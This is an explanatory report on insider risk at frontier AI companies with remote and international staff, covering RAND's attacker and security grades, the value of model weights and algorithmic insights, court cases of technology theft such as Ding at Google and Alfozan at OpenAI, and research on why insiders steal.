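# Managing insider risk at frontier AI companies with remote and international staff

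## What AI companies protect and who the insiders are

Insider risk is the possibility that a person with authorized access to an organization harms it through that access, on purpose or not. Banks, weapons laboratories and chip makers have faced it for decades. Frontier AI companies are the small group of firms that build the most capable AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Insider risk is hard to manage at these companies because their secrets are very valuable to competitors and governments, yet many people have to work with those secrets every day. Many of these people are dispersed staff, who work from home, in foreign offices, while travelling or for contractors elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists insider recruitment and deceptive remote hiring among the ways states already seek access to US AI technology.

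### Model weights and algorithmic insights

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who copies the finished file can run the model, so a thief avoids the cost of developing it and pays only to run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose maker keeps the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organization, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

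A thief who takes a model's weights can also escape its safeguards. A company that offers a model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests and train the model to refuse them. Once the weights are on someone else's computers, the company can't see the requests, and a little further training removes the refusals. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, made this argument in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value when the next generation overtakes it. Nevo granted that age matters for economic or strategic competition, though a theft could still put the thief years ahead. Nevo worried more about misuse, because someone who could do terrible harm with the old model can still do so after a newer one comes out.

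Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, such as a better network design or a new way of cleaning training data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the weights study, illustrates their value. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)). Developers have also been increasing the computing power behind frontier models roughly fivefold a year. Together, these gains increase effective computing power about fourteenfold a year. A company without the insights would need more chips to make up for the missing efficiency gains.

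A thief who steals a weights file gets one model, ready to use, but one who steals a research insight can apply it to every model trained afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had obtained it before publication could have made each of its later language models more useful. Using a stolen insight requires the chips, data and engineers to train models, but a thief without them can still sell the idea to somebody who has them.

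Protecting model weights from being copied also takes different measures from protecting ideas that staff remember. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file to work with it. A company can keep every copy on a few guarded servers, let researchers use the model through an interface that never exposes the weights, and set an alarm for very large outgoing transfers. This suits dispersed staff fairly well, because an engineer in another country can work on a model without holding a copy. Practice has lagged behind. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

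Ideas are much harder to contain. A training recipe can exist simultaneously as code in a repository, as a planning document and in the memories of a few engineers, and a thief can go after whichever is easiest. Some of the most valuable ideas are also among the quickest to explain. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 study thought that an insight like the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Alarms on file transfers would not detect such a leak. Departing employees also keep what they know after they return their laptops. Companies therefore have to limit how many people learn the whole of an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their scheme around compartmentalization, in which each person sees only the information the job needs. This is uncomfortable for researchers because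 they make progress largely by talking to each other.

It is hard to tell how often either kind of secret has been stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one clear leak of a model that was then among the best and a second, debatable case, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. The two counts are consistent only if a leak does not count as theft. That distinction matters little for insider risk, because a trusted person who passes on a copy does the same damage either way.

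### Four kinds of insider

An insider may be an employee, a contractor or a partner. Contractors are included because their access can also expose a company's models. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a third-party contractor, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

A malicious insider decides alone to do harm, perhaps out of grievance or to take something valuable to the next job. A careless insider causes harm unintentionally, by describing unpublished work at a conference or copying files to a convenient but unprotected place. A coerced or recruited insider was an ordinary employee until an outsider applied pressure or offered a reward. RAND lists bribes and extortion among the methods, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add seduction. A planted hire took the job under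 a false identity or in order to steal.

The labels are useful because a measure that works against one kind of insider can be useless against another. Screening before hiring may expose a planted hire's invented past, but it cannot predict that an employee will be offered a bribe three years later. Security training helps careless employees avoid mistakes but does little to stop malicious ones. The same person can also move from one kind to another. For example, a researcher who talks too freely to a stranger over dinner is careless, and becomes a recruited insider if the stranger later pays them for information.

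The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried a good deal about people who mean no harm, although spies get most of the attention. They gave top priority to intelligence gathering through people, which includes employees accidentally revealing something in conversation. They also judged that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees.

The risk of an insider betraying the company grows with the number of people who have access. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined a chief executive who gives 50 people full access to the weights and is 98% sure of each one. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance that at least one is not. Nevo made up the 98%, and the calculation treats the 50 people as independent, which they are not, because colleagues share an employer and grievances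 against it. But even at 99.9% confidence in each person, the chance that at least one is untrustworthy is about 5% for 50 people and 63% for 1,000. No company can know 1,000 employees that well, but it can reduce the number who have access.

### What "international staff" can mean

In arguments about foreign and remote staff, people tend to conflate four facts about a staff member: where they physically work, which country's branch of the company employs them, their nationality, and what they can access.

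An Indian citizen employed by a British subsidiary might spend a month working from a family home in Bengaluru. The location determines who could look at the screen or seize the laptop. The country of employment largely determines which background checks and what monitoring the law allows. Nationality matters for export law because US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. How much harm the person could do depends instead on access, so a US citizen in California who can read the model weights is a bigger risk than a foreign colleague abroad who works on the billing system.

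The word "foreign" is ambiguous at these companies because they have offices in several countries. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and other offices in Europe and Asia. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a researcher can work in person at the head office full-time and still be outside the United States.

Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group of about 40 people called the SL5 Task Force, said in 2025 that an extremely high share of technical staff at AI companies were not US citizens, some of them perhaps in posts that nobody else could fill. Thiergart called these numbers informal, an impression from dealing with the companies. One was a guess that around 70% of technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were East Asian. An engineer of East Asian origin may be a US citizen, and the figure doesn't show who has access to what.

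### RAND's grades of attacker and defense

Whether a company's defenses are good enough depends on who is attacking. Before 2024, several AI companies had published policies that required stronger security for more dangerous models, but companies and policymakers had no shared way to describe what a given set of security measures would achieve. RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* to provide one. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and checked their answers against evidence from real attacks. The report lists only two of these experts as insider-threat specialists.

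RAND's report begins with a catalog of 38 attack vectors, distinct techniques that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. Most are technical or physical, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in. One category, human intelligence, covers bribes, extortion and "candidate placement", RAND's term for getting a planted applicant hired. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about the more exotic techniques, but they largely agreed that insider risk was significant and extended beyond the human-intelligence category, because an employee usually knows where a badly configured server is and can exploit it as well as any hacker can.

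RAND then sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each providing the protection needed against attackers of the same-numbered grade. To assign defenses to levels, RAND had experts score from 1 to 5 how feasible each technique was for each grade of attacker. A defense against a technique generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that technique.

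| Attacker | Roughly equivalent to | Typical actors | Matching defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, **insiders** | SL3 |
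| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, state support | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, state support | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

RAND is less confident that systems at higher security levels would stop their attackers. It says a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one could plausibly claim a system at SL5 would thwart most of its attackers.

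Insiders enter the threat model at SL3. RAND explicitly excludes them from SL2, though it says they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 also covers attackers with about ten people and a million dollars. A disgruntled engineer has far fewer resources but already has access, and RAND groups the two kinds of attacker together because defending against either costs about the same.

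Under that grouping, the OC3 insider is an individual with far fewer resources than a crime syndicate. If an intelligence agency recruits or plants an employee and provides money, technical help and patience, the operation belongs to OC4 or OC5, and a company at SL3 has not prepared for it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise introduce the main structural defense against planted operatives only at the fourth level of their measures to protect insights, where strict barriers confine an operative to one area of research. They concede that detecting the operative remains difficult.

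Their study applies the same grades of attacker to algorithmic insights. It describes 44 attack vectors and five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. These build on the levels for weights, but a company can be at different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. A rating for weights alone therefore does not measure how well the company protects what its researchers know.

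### The levels companies have reached

The most recent estimate of security for model weights comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to a summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A second summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), places them below SL3.

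Earlier estimates are similar. In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. By spring 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed them broadly at SL3 and credited Anthropic with some SL4-type measures, such as letting only pre-approved programs run. If the December reviews are right, that assessment was slightly too high.

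These judgments all come from outsiders or anonymous sources. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) says it is impossible to determine exactly where each company stands. It cites only one statement from a developer, Google's description of its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2", a level that does not cover insiders.

The December news was mostly about Chinese and other state hackers, whom a company at SL3 cannot reliably stop. The words "at or just below" matter as much for insider risk, because SL3 is the first level at which RAND expects a company to withstand its own employees. A company just below SL3 may not yet be able to stop a single determined employee acting without a foreign government's involvement.

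## How insiders have taken technology secrets

Outsiders know about insider theft mostly from court files. Six cases from 2015 to 2026 show its range. Google, Google's self-driving car project, Twitter and xAI had one each, and OpenAI had two. The cases differ in how much has been proved. Guilty verdicts or pleas established at least some of the allegations in the Google, self-driving and Twitter cases. One OpenAI case, which involves a hidden recorder, has led to a criminal charge that no jury has heard. The other OpenAI case and the xAI case consist of a company's claims about a former employee in civil litigation.

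### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen also known as Leon Ding, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics chips run machine-learning jobs efficiently in Google's data centers. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the machines Google uses to train its largest models.

Ding uploaded Google files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in their first indictment, in March 2024, and more than 1,000 in their second, in February 2025. The files described Google's in-house AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not mention model weights, and the files Ding took were closer to algorithmic insights than to a finished model.

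He already had access to Google's files. According to the indictment, he copied text from them into another program on his work laptop, saved it as new documents and uploaded those to his own cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection.

Within weeks of the first upload, the head of a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. He later went to China and helped Rongshu raise money from investors. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Zhisuan, and become its chief executive. Zhisuan's investor material cited experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to replicate and upgrade it. According to prosecutors, Ding did not tell Google about either company.

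Ding's job was in California, but according to the indictment he was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, in the middle of his year of copying, and again in December 2023. On three days of the December trip, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building, so the entry log showed him at work in the United States. The indictment does not name the colleague or explain what Ding had told them. Badge records alone therefore cannot establish where a company's staff are.

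Google discovered the theft in two stages. On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files from China, and this time Google noticed. When an investigator questioned him six days later, he said he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any files he held. He booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned on 26 December. On 29 December Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Google cut off his access and reviewed his network history only after learning this, and the review revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

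About 19 months passed between the first upload and its discovery, although Google already had the logs that revealed it. After the December alert, Google conducted an interview and obtained a signed promise, but it did not fully search those logs until it learned of a public talk in Beijing.

A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The two offenses share most of their elements but differ in who is meant to benefit. Trade-secret theft requires an intent to benefit anyone other than the owner, including the thief's own startup. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or something it controls. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for trade-secret theft.

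In August 2026 the trial judge overturned the espionage convictions. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found the evidence too weak to prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. Prosecutors can appeal this kind of ruling because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

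News stories from early 2026 that describe Ding as a convicted spy are therefore out of date. The ruling also affects how alarming the case should be, because on the surviving convictions, one engineer with a laptop who wanted to start a company took more than 1,000 files from Google. Under RAND's scheme, a company at SL3 should be able to stop an individual insider like this, who is a much less capable threat than an operation run by a foreign intelligence agency.

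### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, has been a legal resident of the United States since September 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* describes him as an engineer on a product team. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He has not been convicted and is presumed innocent.

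According to the criminal complaint, as described in the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI worked out that it had been there since about 28 September. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with government. Alfozan, the person arrested, had no authority to use the room or join those meetings.

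In *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, Gioino (2026) describes the FBI's account of the preparations. About six weeks before the device was installed, Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal AI agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. In late September, somebody used a chatbot account linked to his wife to design a small recorder with encrypted storage. The complaint does not charge her. Fortune, which published the article, asked OpenAI whether the questions to its internal agent had triggered an alert before staff found the recorder, but had received no answer by publication.

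The room had no camera when the device was planted. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including for about four hours on the 28th. After the device was discovered, OpenAI began working with the FBI, and a new camera in the room filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. The complaint dates the planting a week earlier, although some later news reports describe this footage as showing him plant the device. Also on 5 October, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board. OpenAI also said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and identify who planted it.

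Prosecutors charged him with a single violation of the federal Wiretap Act, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The charge also covers attempts to intercept a conversation, which mattered in October because nobody could show that the recorder had captured anything. OpenAI had copied the recorder's memory card, but Gioino reports from the affidavit that none of the files could be recovered or decrypted.

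Alfozan's Saudi connection emerged in the dispute over bail. He held a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest. In a detention filing reported by WIRED and summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), prosecutors said he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal was allegedly recruiting him for a job on a Saudi AI project. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal wrote in May, and Alfozan allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement.

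Prosecutors also pointed to help that Alfozan received from Saudi officials after his arrest. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports the allegation that his wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia in business class on tickets bought by a Saudi military official. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail. At the hearing on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would stand if bail were $10 million and compared it to a blank check. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Tse found a "significant" risk of flight and kept Alfozan in jail.

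This is stronger evidence about whether Alfozan would return for trial than about why anyone planted a recorder. Governments help citizens who face charges abroad, and many engineers discuss jobs with people in their home country. The messages would fit either an engineer whom a foreign state had recruited as a source or one it wanted to hire. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting as a foreign agent or with stealing trade secrets.

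Prosecutors' allegations grew in November. On the 24th, Moon (2026) reported their claims that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files. The article's headline, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, presents the recording as fact, but it has not been established.

Judge Tse released Alfozan that same day. The defense had argued in a motion that prosecutors admitted having "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over. Tse sided with the defense, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," as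 quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He must pay half of his $1 million bail, and three old friends are guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

The next day, the government asked the court to revoke the release. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes much stronger claims than those in the October complaint. Investigators say they found dozens of recordings of meetings, at least one of them with representatives of a foreign government, and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. They also allege contacts with the Saudi ministry for communications and information technology. His lawyer says he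 has complied with every condition and will not flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 3 December as the hearing date for the motion.

If the recordings exist, they would have to come from other devices or earlier dates. The recorder that OpenAI found sat behind a television for two days, so it is unlikely to have captured dozens of meetings, and nobody could read its memory card. OpenAI would therefore have noticed nothing for a longer period before it quickly found this recorder.

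In October, OpenAI said publicly that nobody had taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026). The later allegations do not necessarily contradict this, because a recording of executives discussing a research result and a photograph of a product plan fall into none of those categories. The statement could be true even if the company had lost some of its best ideas. It would be wrong if the Dropbox files included source code, but "confidential files" is too vague a description to tell.

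### Engineers who changed employers

Anthony Levandowski's case is the standard precedent in Silicon Valley. He was a senior engineer in California on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, and he worked on lidar, the laser sensors that detect a car's surroundings. Waymo said that in December 2015, about six weeks before he resigned, he downloaded some 14,000 design files to his company laptop, copied files to an external drive and then wiped the laptop. His next company, Otto, made self-driving trucks, and the ride-hailing firm Uber bought it within months.

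Waymo grew more suspicious about a year after the downloads, when a parts supplier sent it an email apparently meant for Uber. The attached drawing of an Uber circuit board closely resembled Waymo's own design. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017 and settled a year later for Uber stock worth about $245 million. Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft in 2019. He pleaded guilty to one count, which involved a single document that tracked the project's progress, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The figure of 14,000 files that most retellings repeat comes from Waymo's civil claims, not from the criminal conviction.

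xAI's suit against Xuechen Li, filed in August 2025, describes a much faster exit. Li was an early engineer there and helped develop Grok, the company's chatbot. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential material about its AI technology from his work laptop to a personal system, then renamed files and deleted logs to hide it. He had sold about $7 million of company stock, had accepted a job at OpenAI and resigned three days after the copying. xAI says a review of its security logs exposed the transfer about two weeks after he left, and that he admitted taking files when its representatives met him. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

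xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging a wider campaign to hire away its staff and its secrets, and Lin dismissed that case. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's analysis, explains that xAI had described misconduct by former employees without connecting OpenAI to it. The complaint gave no plausible ground for thinking that OpenAI had encouraged the theft, and it did not allege that OpenAI had received or used the material.

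The same analysis notes that even with a better complaint, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI actually used its secrets, an issue the court never reached. Waymo could compare a drawing of a circuit board with its own, but a finished model may not show whether a training technique was taken from a competitor or developed independently. A lawsuit after the theft therefore protects algorithmic insights much less than it protects hardware.

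OpenAI has made a similar complaint about a former Apple employee who worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026), OpenAI alleges in a filing of 14 October that the person sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts on 2 June, their last day at OpenAI. The files allegedly contained detailed images, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information. OpenAI says it found the transfers in an internal technical review and that the person had presented OpenAI's plans to senior managers at Apple.

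Apple denies this. Its lawyers say an internal search found no OpenAI files in repositories connected with the employee's work, and that the phone numbers OpenAI cited do not match the one the employee used for work at Apple. They also say nobody had told Apple about the alleged presentation. No court has decided whether the transfer was theft. Apple had already sued OpenAI in July over secrets it said former Apple staff had taken to OpenAI, so each company has a reason to describe an untidy departure as a crime.

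### Saudi recruitment at Twitter

The Twitter case is the clearest proven example in this group of a foreign government recruiting someone inside a technology company. It involved two employees in San Francisco: Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships for the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who maintained the service. Neither job required looking up Saudi dissidents' private details, but Twitter's internal tools let both men do it.

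The Saudis wanted information about anonymous critics of their government. Prosecutors said that Abouammo received a luxury watch and about $300,000, much of it after he left Twitter in May 2015. Alzabarah began looking up accounts in bulk that month, shortly after meeting a Saudi official. AP's *Saudi court upholds 20-year term for critic, draws US rebuke* puts the total at over 6,000 accounts, including nearly three dozen usernames that the kingdom had wanted disclosed. The Saudis sought user data rather than technology, but paying someone who already has access would work just as well for obtaining a training recipe.

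*The New York Times* reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about Alzabarah in late 2015. Managers confronted him that December, took his laptop and sent him home. He flew to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day. US prosecutors charged him in 2019, but he was out of their reach. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent and of several other offenses, and the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. The Supreme Court later agreed to consider whether prosecutors had brought one lesser count in the wrong district.

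A court in Saudi Arabia sentenced Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, a Saudi aid worker, to 20 years for criticizing the government on Twitter. AP reports that the case against him may have stemmed from the Twitter infiltration. If so, the infiltration did its worst harm to someone outside the company.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Position | What left, or allegedly left | Where the person worked | Discovery | Legal position |
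|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Software engineer | More than 1,000 files on AI chips and data-center systems | California, with long stays in China | About 19 months after the first upload, following news of a pitch in Beijing | Theft convictions stand; judge acquitted him of economic espionage |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Product engineer | Allegedly, recordings of meetings, uploaded files and photographs | San Francisco office | Staff found one recorder after about two days | One wiretap charge; no conviction |
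| Levandowski, Waymo | Senior engineer | About 14,000 design files, according to Waymo | California | About a year later, through a supplier's email | Guilty plea to one count; presidential pardon |
| Li, xAI | AI engineer | Allegedly, confidential material on AI technology | California | About two weeks after he left, in security logs | Civil suit; temporary limits on his work |
| Employee who returned to Apple, OpenAI | Hardware staff | Allegedly, more than 100 files on an unreleased device | Not reported | Internal review after the person had left | Civil claims; Apple denies them |
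| Abouammo and Alzabarah, Twitter | Partnerships manager; engineer | Private data from over 6,000 accounts | San Francisco office | After about six months, through an intelligence warning | Jury convicted Abouammo; Alzabarah fled |

Most of these people had another job or company to go to. Levandowski, Li and the employee who returned to Apple all took files, or allegedly did, in their last six weeks of employment. Ding had a job offer and later his own company, but he began copying files about a month before the offer and a year and a half before he resigned. A company that checked only the last few weeks of each departing employee's activity would have missed nearly everything Ding took.

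None of the six cases involved someone hired to work from home or posted to a foreign office, and all the known locations are in California. Ding's case comes closest to remote or international work, because he spent months in China while holding a job in the United States and allegedly had help appearing to be present. An attendance rule would have done little to stop the others, and in the recorder case the alleged method depended on being physically present.

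Companies mostly found out late, and often by luck. A supplier misdirected an email, an intelligence service passed on a warning, and somebody looked behind a television. Companies did identify the transfers by reviewing their own records in the xAI case and in OpenAI's claims about the returning Apple employee, but only after each person had left.

### Why public cases are a biased sample

The six cases in the table are too few to show that office staff are the main danger or that worries about remote and foreign workers are exaggerated. Even if people working remotely or abroad committed 30% of all such thefts, there would be about a 17% chance (0.7^5) that five independent cases with a known location would all involve office staff. The table also can't show which group steals at a higher rate, because nobody has published how many people with comparable access work in offices and how many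 work remotely or abroad.

A larger sample would not remove the bias, because the public learns of a theft only after several steps. The company has to notice the theft, then report it to the authorities or sue, rather than quietly dismiss the person to avoid embarrassment. Prosecutors or lawyers then need usable evidence and a defendant they can reach.

A hypothetical example shows how much prosecuted cases can misrepresent who steals secrets. Office staff and staff abroad each commit 100 thefts. The company detects 40 by office staff and 20 by staff abroad, and reports half of those it detects in each group. Prosecutors bring 15 cases against office staff but only 2 against staff abroad, because foreign courts and police control the evidence and the suspects. Office staff then account for 88% of the 17 public cases, although the two groups stole equally often. With other numbers, the bias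 could run the other way. Remote staff do nearly all their work through connections that a company can log, so their thefts might be easier to detect than secrets passed on in an office conversation.

The apparent link with departure has the same weakness. Companies examine employees' files most closely when those employees resign, especially to join a rival, so thefts around a departure are more likely to be discovered. An employee who copies documents for a foreign intelligence service and stays for ten years doesn't prompt that check. The delays in the table are also unreliable as averages, because companies may not publicize attempts they stop immediately, and undiscovered thefts have no delay to measure.

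Court cases also overrepresent thefts that leave records. Ding's prosecutors could show a jury the documents he copied. If a researcher explains a training method to a friend at a rival company over dinner, the conversation leaves no file or log, and probably never leads to a case. People who leak through carelessness seldom appear in criminal courts. Planted hires, including the North Koreans who take remote jobs under false names, tend to face charges of fraud or identity theft, so a list of trade-secret cases leaves them out.

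Official priorities also shape the sample. When the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, the director of national intelligence tied it to the "global super intelligence race", and the FBI director called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Investigators who look harder for theft with a foreign connection will find more of it. Defendants' nationalities therefore depend partly on where investigators looked, and are a poor guide to how likely a given foreign employee is to steal.

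Individual cases are better evidence of how insiders take secrets than of how often they do. One conviction is enough to show that an engineer at Google could copy confidential files for a year without the company stopping it. A company can test its own defenses against the same sequence of events, for instance by checking whether an alert about one upload would lead anyone to look for earlier ones.

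## Why insiders act and why organizations miss them

Court cases show how particular people took secrets. To learn why, researchers have compared many such cases, looking for what the insiders had in common and what their employers overlooked. The US defense establishment funded much of this research. Little of it concerns AI companies, and nearly all of it is based on people who were caught.

### Theft at the end of a job

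The best-known research on stolen company secrets comes from CERT, a security program at Carnegie Mellon University. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011) studied 48 insider thefts that were committed and prosecuted in the United States and left enough records to reconstruct. Through group discussion, they sorted the cases into 27 in which an "entitled independent" acted mostly alone and 21 in which an "ambitious leader" recruited insiders for a larger plan.

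The entitled independent starts out as a keen employee. After long hours on a product, the employee comes to feel they own it, and praise can strengthen that feeling. Then the company refuses a raise, a promotion or a move, and the employee looks for another job and takes the work along. These thefts involved little planning, and only 22% of the thieves actively deceived their employer. More than a third had no definite use for the material and took it just in case.

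The evidence that these insiders felt entitled to what they stole is weaker than the label suggests. Moore and colleagues had interviews in only some cases, and they relied on the finding that 60% of this group had either helped develop what they stole or signed an agreement about who owned it. But a signed agreement shows only that the company claimed ownership. Only a third of the group had expressed dissatisfaction.

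Planning began more than a month before the insider left in 71% of leader cases, compared with 33% of independent cases. In leader cases, deception was also about twice as common, and grievance was rare (10%, or two people). In about half of them, the lead insider had access to only part of the target and had to get the rest, usually by recruiting colleagues. Weeks before leaving the country with a company laptop, one asked her supervisor for a special project involving highly sensitive information. Compartmentalization therefore limits what one person can take and also forces a thief to ask for access or help, which other people can notice.

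Across both groups, 56% stole something within a month of leaving, and 65% had already accepted another job or started a competing business. But 29% began stealing more than a month before they left, as Linwei Ding did at Google. These figures don't make resignation suspicious in itself, because AI engineers often change employers and the study didn't compare the thieves with people who left without stealing.

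Twelve of the 48 thefts were meant to benefit a foreign company or government. Moore and colleagues put all twelve in the leader group, partly by definition, because they counted affinity with a country as a kind of recruitment. The result therefore can't show that foreign-born staff are easier to recruit. They also warn that their findings "cannot be generalized with any degree of confidence" to other cases, but people who quote the percentages often omit this warning.

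### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) proposes a psychological model of how an ordinary employee becomes dangerous. It draws on earlier studies and case reports of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence. Shaw, a clinical psychologist, had also worked on the CERT study, so the two works are not fully independent. The model has four steps, and risk grows as the steps accumulate. One example in the paper is Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified files in 2010.

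1. **Predisposition.** The person arrives with a vulnerability, such as a psychiatric or drinking problem, poor social skills, a record of breaking rules, or ties to an adversary. Manning had long-standing psychological difficulties and friends among hackers.
2. **Stressor.** Something at home, at work or in the person's finances adds pressure. Manning's family had broken up, and military service was going badly.
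3. **Concerning behavior.** The strain becomes visible to others. Manning posted a video of the inside of a secure facility on YouTube and reacted violently to performance counseling.
4. **Poor organizational response.** Managers do nothing, or they make matters worse. The Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Manning and advice against deployment. After the violent episode it took away her weapon but left her access to classified systems.

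The last step is the most useful to employers because it is the only one they control. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whom a company dismissed for monitoring executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said he did it because security staff had humiliated him. They also cite a study in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems. Firing a suspect before closing all their accounts may lead to the attack the company wanted to prevent.

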